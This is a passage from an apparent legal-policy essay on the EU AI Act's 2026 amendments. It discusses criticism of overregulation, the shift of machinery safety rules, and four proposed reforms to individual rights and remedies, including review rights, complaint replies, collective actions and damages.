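Some critics think the Act is already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because the EU gained time without fixing the problems. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports a wider split over the EU's deregulation, which industry finds too slow and digital rights groups find excessive.

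A legislator can choose the amount of paperwork and the number of individual rights separately. Someone who agrees with Raposo would probably not want lawsuits added to the existing paperwork, but a legislator could shorten the technical file and let people claim compensation if a system harms them unlawfully. Companies would then have more freedom in how they comply and more reason to worry about whether their systems harm people. Small firms might dislike this exchange, because they can plan for the cost of a file more easily than the cost of a lawsuit.

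The 2026 amendments postponed most of the preventive rules without giving people stronger rights in return, leaving Articles 85 and 86 almost unchanged. If prevention is the reason for giving people few rights, the delay weakens that reason until the rules begin to apply, and for longer where older systems remain exempt. The new bans on sexual imagery and the AI Office's power to act on complaints are improvements, but they do not help a rejected job applicant.

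The change for machinery affected a different group, workers. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague of the driver steps out from behind some boxes, and the system fails to recognise him. The forklift has kept no record that would show the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

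The amendments removed machinery from the rules that apply directly to high-risk AI. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery regulation. Ståhl and Romani say manufacturers can use AI standards in the meantime, but warn that standards cannot create protection the law does not guarantee. They also fear that a narrower definition of a safety component could leave out systems such as AI-supported brakes.

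The delay is less serious than it sounds. The high-risk rules for other Annex I products, such as lifts and medical devices, also begin in August 2028. From January 2027, the machinery regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Workers will be worse off if the Commission is late or writes weaker safeguards, but they have not lost a right to an explanation, because Article 86 never covered Annex I systems. The change moved a safety problem from one product law to another and had little effect on the balance between product safety and individual rights.

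### Four possible reforms

Legislators could give anyone entitled to an explanation under Article 86 a right to contest the decision by asking a person to reconsider it. This would meet the objection that people can learn about a mistake without being able to correct it. It would matter most to job applicants and students whom a person rejects after getting advice from AI.

Suppose the supermarket chain rejects 10,000 applicants a year, 2% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The chain would spend 100 hours a year on reviews. That number would rise quickly if applicants had chatbots write their requests, and some employers might stop using ranking tools. The right would also do little for applicants if the reviewer only looked at the same score again, so the law would have to require a reviewer with the information and authority to change the result.

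Article 85 could require an authority to tell complainants within a fixed time what it has done and why. Complainants would then know that someone had read their complaint, and a court would have a reasoned reply to review. The AI Office already has to give national authorities such a reply.

The main drawback of giving complainants stronger rights is that handling their complaints takes up inspectors' time. In interviews for a 2024 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, staff of data protection authorities said that the number of complaints left them too little time for their own investigations. The AI Act could make this problem worse, because anyone may complain, including competitors. Legislators could reserve full reasons for decisions and court review for people affected by the AI system, and give everyone else a short acknowledgement.

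Article 110 lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. Extending this to job applicants, workers and people who deal with public authorities would answer the best argument for leaving out individual rights, which is that individuals cannot bear the burden of enforcement and often cannot see the harm. A union could use the figures for all 40 employers to ask a court to stop the ranking tool, without identifying any of the 2,000 women.

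Companies would face more lawsuits, including some about requirements that are still unclear. Organisations would choose which cases to bring, and might sue a famous company rather than a small one whose tool does more damage. The existing requirement that organisations get official approval limits abuse, but it also excludes small groups that know a problem well.

A damages clause like Article 82 of the GDPR would end the dispute over whether the Act's duties support private claims. It would also partly answer Smuha and Yeung's criticism, because a provider that wrongly judged a risk acceptable might have to pay for the consequences.

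The clause would not solve the problem of proof. At a single employer, about 50 of the 780 rejected women missed the shortlist because of the gap. If a court valued a lost place at €1,000, the provider would owe €50,000. Since nobody can identify the 50, the court would need a special rule to divide the money among all 780, who would receive about €64 each. Hardly anyone would sue individually for that amount, but an organisation could claim it for all of them, which would give the provider a reason to close the gap.

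The clause could be expensive for firms that acted in good faith, because thousands of claims might depend on how a court interprets "sufficiently representative" data. Legislators could avoid this by limiting damages to breaches of clearer duties, such as the bans, the notice to applicants and the explanation. But that would exclude Article 10, which the women's claim would depend on.
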